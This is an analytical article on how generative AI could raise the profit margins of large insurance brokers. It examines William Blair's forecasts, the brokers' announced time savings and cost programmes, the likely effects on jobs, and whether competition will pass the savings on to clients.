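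The William Blair report puts savings on administration at 15% to 20% in its summary and table, but at 12.5% to 17.5% in a later passage. The lower range is probably a slip, because that passage still puts the gain at 2 to 2.5 points, which would require savings of 16% to 20%. Using the lower range would make little difference, since the total gain would be 4.8 to 8.1 points instead of 5.2 to 8.4.

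If revenue stayed the same, a margin gain of 5.2 to 8.4 percentage points would raise a broker's profit by 17% to 28%. That increase would be large but not unusually fast. Klauber and colleagues' forecast works out at 0.5 to 1.6 points a year. The five largest brokers' average margin rose by about 0.8 points a year, from 22.9% in 2016 to 30.2% in 2025, mostly before they made much use of generative AI.

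Klauber and colleagues attribute most of the earlier rise to brokers moving routine work into shared service centres and making their offices use the same systems. Gallagher had 2,700 people in such centres in 2016 and has 18,300 now, about a quarter of its staff. Klauber and colleagues see AI as the next stage of the same effort, so their forecast doesn't separate the savings from AI from those that further centralisation would have brought without it.

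Centralisation also affects which brokers can use AI well. Aon set up a single unit for its routine work nearly a decade ago, so it can introduce a tool once and use it across the company. Brown & Brown, which has the highest margin of the five brokers at 35.0%, gives its offices more independence. Klauber and colleagues expect its margin to rise by one percentage point by 2030, compared with 4.4 points at Aon. They forecast an average margin of 33.3% for the five in 2030, a gain of about three points in five years, so they seem to expect gains at the slower end of their own range.

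William Blair has a commercial interest in these companies. It trades the shares of all five and says it expects to receive or will seek investment banking fees from each within three months. It also recommends buying Aon and Gallagher, and higher margins are a large part of its argument.

### What the brokers say they have achieved

Klauber and colleagues collected the time savings that brokers have announced. The largest are for standard documents, such as the certificate of insurance, a short document that a builder might show a customer to prove it has cover.

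| Broker | Task | Before | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | Check a policy | 48 hours | 30 minutes | 99% |
| Aon | Issue a certificate of insurance | Several hours | Under 5 minutes | 95% |
| Aon | Send an invoice | 22 days | 11 days | 50% |
| WTW | Process a change to a policy | – | – | 90% |
| Ryan Specialty | Process a request for cover | About 24 hours | Under 2 hours | Over 90% |
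| Gallagher | Summarise past claims | 150 minutes | 100 minutes | 33% |
| Gallagher | Prepare a marketing spreadsheet | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Gallagher | Write a quote letter | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 33% |
| Gallagher | Enter data in the agency's system | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 25% |

Aon's figures are hard to compare with Gallagher's, which look more like working time. Aon's 22 days for an invoice must include waiting, and its 48 hours for a policy check probably do too. Clients benefit from a shorter wait, but the broker saves money only by cutting the hours its staff work. If an account needs each of Gallagher's four tasks once, the total falls from 295 minutes to 195, a saving of about a third.

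The brokers also chose which results to announce. WTW's 90% figure comes from one team, which handles insurance sold through groups and associations. Marsh reported only a 20% improvement in how quickly it takes in documents.

### Why a faster task saves less money

The private broker HUB International introduced Claude in the last quarter of 2025 and reports an 85% increase in productivity on selected tasks. It also reports that employees save an average of 2.5 hours a week, about 6% of a 40-hour week. Employees spend most of their time on other work, so even a large improvement in a few tasks has a modest effect on the whole job.

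In WTW's call centres, an AI tool that writes up notes cut the work after each call by 33%, across 1.6 million calls. If this work used to take three minutes per call and WTW handles that many calls in a year, the tool would save one minute per call, or about 26,700 hours a year. That is the work of roughly 15 full-time employees. WTW's revenue is thousands of times what it pays 15 call-centre employees.

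The time AI saves is also spread in small amounts across employees. If ten people each save half a day a week, the broker frees up the equivalent of one employee, but it saves a salary only if it can reorganise the work among nine people. Otherwise, staff may answer clients sooner or check documents more carefully, which improves the service without lowering costs.

Klauber and colleagues give two more reasons to expect smaller savings than the brokers' announcements suggest. First, brokers have to pay for the AI, and the bill grows as staff use it more. Gallagher's employees already send 1.6 million prompts a month and Marsh's send 2 million. Second, brokers train future client-facing staff in service jobs. Someone who has spent three years comparing policies knows what to look for when negotiating one, so a broker that stopped hiring juniors could run short of experienced people later.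 Administrative jobs matter less for training, which is partly why Klauber and colleagues expect larger percentage savings there.

### The plans for 2026 to 2031

WTW announced the most detailed plan, called Propel, with its second-quarter results on 30 July. It expects to spend about $625 million in cash by the end of 2028 and eventually save about $400 million a year. It would reinvest $50 million of the yearly savings in growth and keep $350 million. It aims for a margin of about 30% in 2028, up from 25.2% in 2025.

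The $350 million is 3.6% of WTW's 2025 revenue, and will be a smaller percentage if revenue grows. Propel could therefore supply most of the planned increase in margin, but not all of it. WTW's margin was already improving, with a rise of one percentage point in the second quarter, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Willis Towers Watson PLC Earnings Call*. WTW had previously promised about one point a year in its Risk & Broking segment alone, according to TIKR's *Willis Towers Watson’s Q2 Earnings Beat Came With a $625 Million Catch*. The new target is still ambitious, since a month before the announcement Klauber and colleagues expected WTW to reach a margin of only 28.2% by 2030.

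Insurance Business' *Behind WTW's AI number* (2026) calls Propel's figures an ambition and describes what WTW already uses. WTW's Neuron platform, which connects brokers to insurers, handles cyber insurance in North America and property insurance in the UK. WTW says insurers can return quotes on one international property scheme in minutes instead of days. It plans to combine Neuron with the tools of Newfront, the broker it bought in January for up to $1.3 billion.

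Marsh started earlier, in October 2025, when Marsh McLennan, as it was then called, brought its technology and operations staff together in a central unit. Its Thrive plan originally aimed to save $400 million over three years at a cost of about $500 million, partly through "automation efforts and workforce actions", according to Insurance Journal's *An Unsustainable Trend* (2025). In October 2026 Marsh raised the target to $600 million. That is more than WTW's $400 million but a smaller share of 2025 revenue, at about 2.2% compared with 4.1%.

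Gallagher gave targets for each layer of cost at its investor day in June, with potential savings of 5% in sales, 10% to 15% in client support and 20% to 30% in administration over three to five years. With the average cost structure in William Blair's table, those savings would add 6.9 to 9.6 points to the margin. That is more than Klauber and colleagues expect from the industry, in about half the time. But they forecast that Gallagher's margin will rise by only 4.5 points by 2030, so they don't seem to expect all the savings to reach profit by then.

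In June, Gallagher also raised a separate savings target, for its merger with AssuredPartners, from $300 million to $325 million by early 2028. Gallagher would save much of that money without any AI, for instance by closing duplicate offices. But it also expects to have all of AssuredPartners' branches on one management system by mid-2027, which would make an AI tool much easier to introduce because every branch would store its records in the same way.

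### The effect on jobs

The clearest example is Acrisure, a large private broker, which has announced plans to cut about 11% of its workforce by the end of 2027, citing advances in AI and other technology. Companies can have other reasons for such cuts, and falling insurance rates currently give every broker a reason to spend less.

The big public brokers have mostly described their savings in dollars. Andrew Krasner, WTW's finance chief, said Propel would "better align our workforce with strategic priorities", as MarshBerry reported. That probably means some people will lose their jobs. If all of the $400 million came from pay, it would be about 7% of what WTW spent on salaries and benefits in 2025. Some will come from other costs, such as software and offices. But service and administrative jobs usually pay less than the average at a broker, so cutting 7% of the pay bill could mean cutting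 more than 7% of the jobs.

Marsh, which has more than 90,000 employees, is shrinking its staff partly by not replacing everyone who leaves, which Sellers (2026), in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs*, reports as a plan to "harvest some attrition". If 10% of its staff left in a year and Marsh replaced two-thirds of them, it would have about 3,000 fewer employees without dismissing anyone. Marsh's executives say they will use the savings to hire more people who bring in clients, while service and administrative jobs decline.

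Klauber and colleagues expect the large brokers to slow their hiring of service staff rather than make deep cuts. That is plausible because the brokers are growing. If the work in Gallagher's service centres grew by 5% a year, roughly in line with its organic revenue growth, the centres would need about 21,200 people after three years, up from 18,300. If AI saved 15% of the work, they would need about 18,000. Gallagher could keep nearly all its current staff there, but it would not create the roughly 2,900 jobs it otherwise would have. Most of the people affected would be applicants who never got an offer, so layoff figures would not include them.

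The result depends heavily on growth. If the workload at the same centres did not grow for three years, a 15% saving would remove more than 2,700 existing jobs. Brokers with little organic growth, such as Brown & Brown, are therefore less able to adopt AI without cutting staff.

### Who keeps the savings?

Competition could force brokers to pass the savings on to clients. If AI makes broking cheaper for all of them, any one of them can lower its price, and the others may have to match it. A small price cut would cancel out the savings. A broker with $100 of revenue and $70 of costs that saves $5.20 with AI would be back to a $30 profit if it had to lower its prices by 5.2%. For a broker on a 15% commission, that would mean a cut to about 14.2%. Even the highest saving in William Blair's range would disappear if the commission fell to about 13.7%.

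The same $5.20 could instead offset a permanent loss of 5.2% of revenue to chatbots and AI-based rivals, even if the broker cut no other costs. That would easily cover the loss if Gallagher is right that less than 2% of its revenue is exposed, but not the loss of 10% or more that Bank of America's analysts considered possible for the industry.

Klauber and colleagues reply that brokers compete on service, access to insurers and the quality of cover more than on price. The company in their example, which pays its broker $800,000 a year, may be buying hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. If it switches brokers, insurers may have to assess its risks again, and a mistake in the new policies could cost far more than a lower fee would save. They add that start-ups lack the large brokers' data.

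This is a good answer to competition from start-ups but a weaker one to competition among the large brokers. Aon and Marsh both have long records and plenty of data, so a client could move from one to the other without trusting an unproven company. High retention doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't measure how much clients pay.

The brokers' history better supports William Blair's view. Their margins rose by about seven percentage points between 2016 and 2025 while commission percentages hardly changed, so the brokers kept some of the savings from centralisation. But part of the rise came from higher insurance prices and interest rates, which brought in more income for the same work. Between 2007 and 2016, the five brokers' revenue grew by 65% while their average margin stayed at about 23%.

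Brokers may also have to share the savings with their staff. Salespeople receive an estimated 20% to 25% of revenue, and a good one can take clients to a rival. *Poaching wars* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Marsh spent $30 million in one quarter fighting rivals over staff. At that rate it would spend $120 million a year, a fifth of Thrive's target. If AI lets each salesperson handle more clients, the best ones become more valuable and can ask for higher pay.

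Marsh's latest results show no clear gain in margin yet. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating income rose 6% to $1.5 billion on revenue of $6.86 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Q3 2026* (2026). Revenue grew faster, by about 8%, based on Klauber and colleagues' forecast that revenue of $6.67 billion would be 5% growth. Reinsurance revenue fell, while management consulting, which is less profitable than broking, grew 14%. Thrive is still at an early stage, and Klauber and colleagues expect it to have more effect in 2027.

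Large clients are likely to share in the savings before small ones. Those that pay their broker a fee can ask for a lower one when they know the work takes less time. A small bakery whose broker earns a standard commission from the insurer has no fee to negotiate, so its premium may stay the same even if AI does most of the paperwork.
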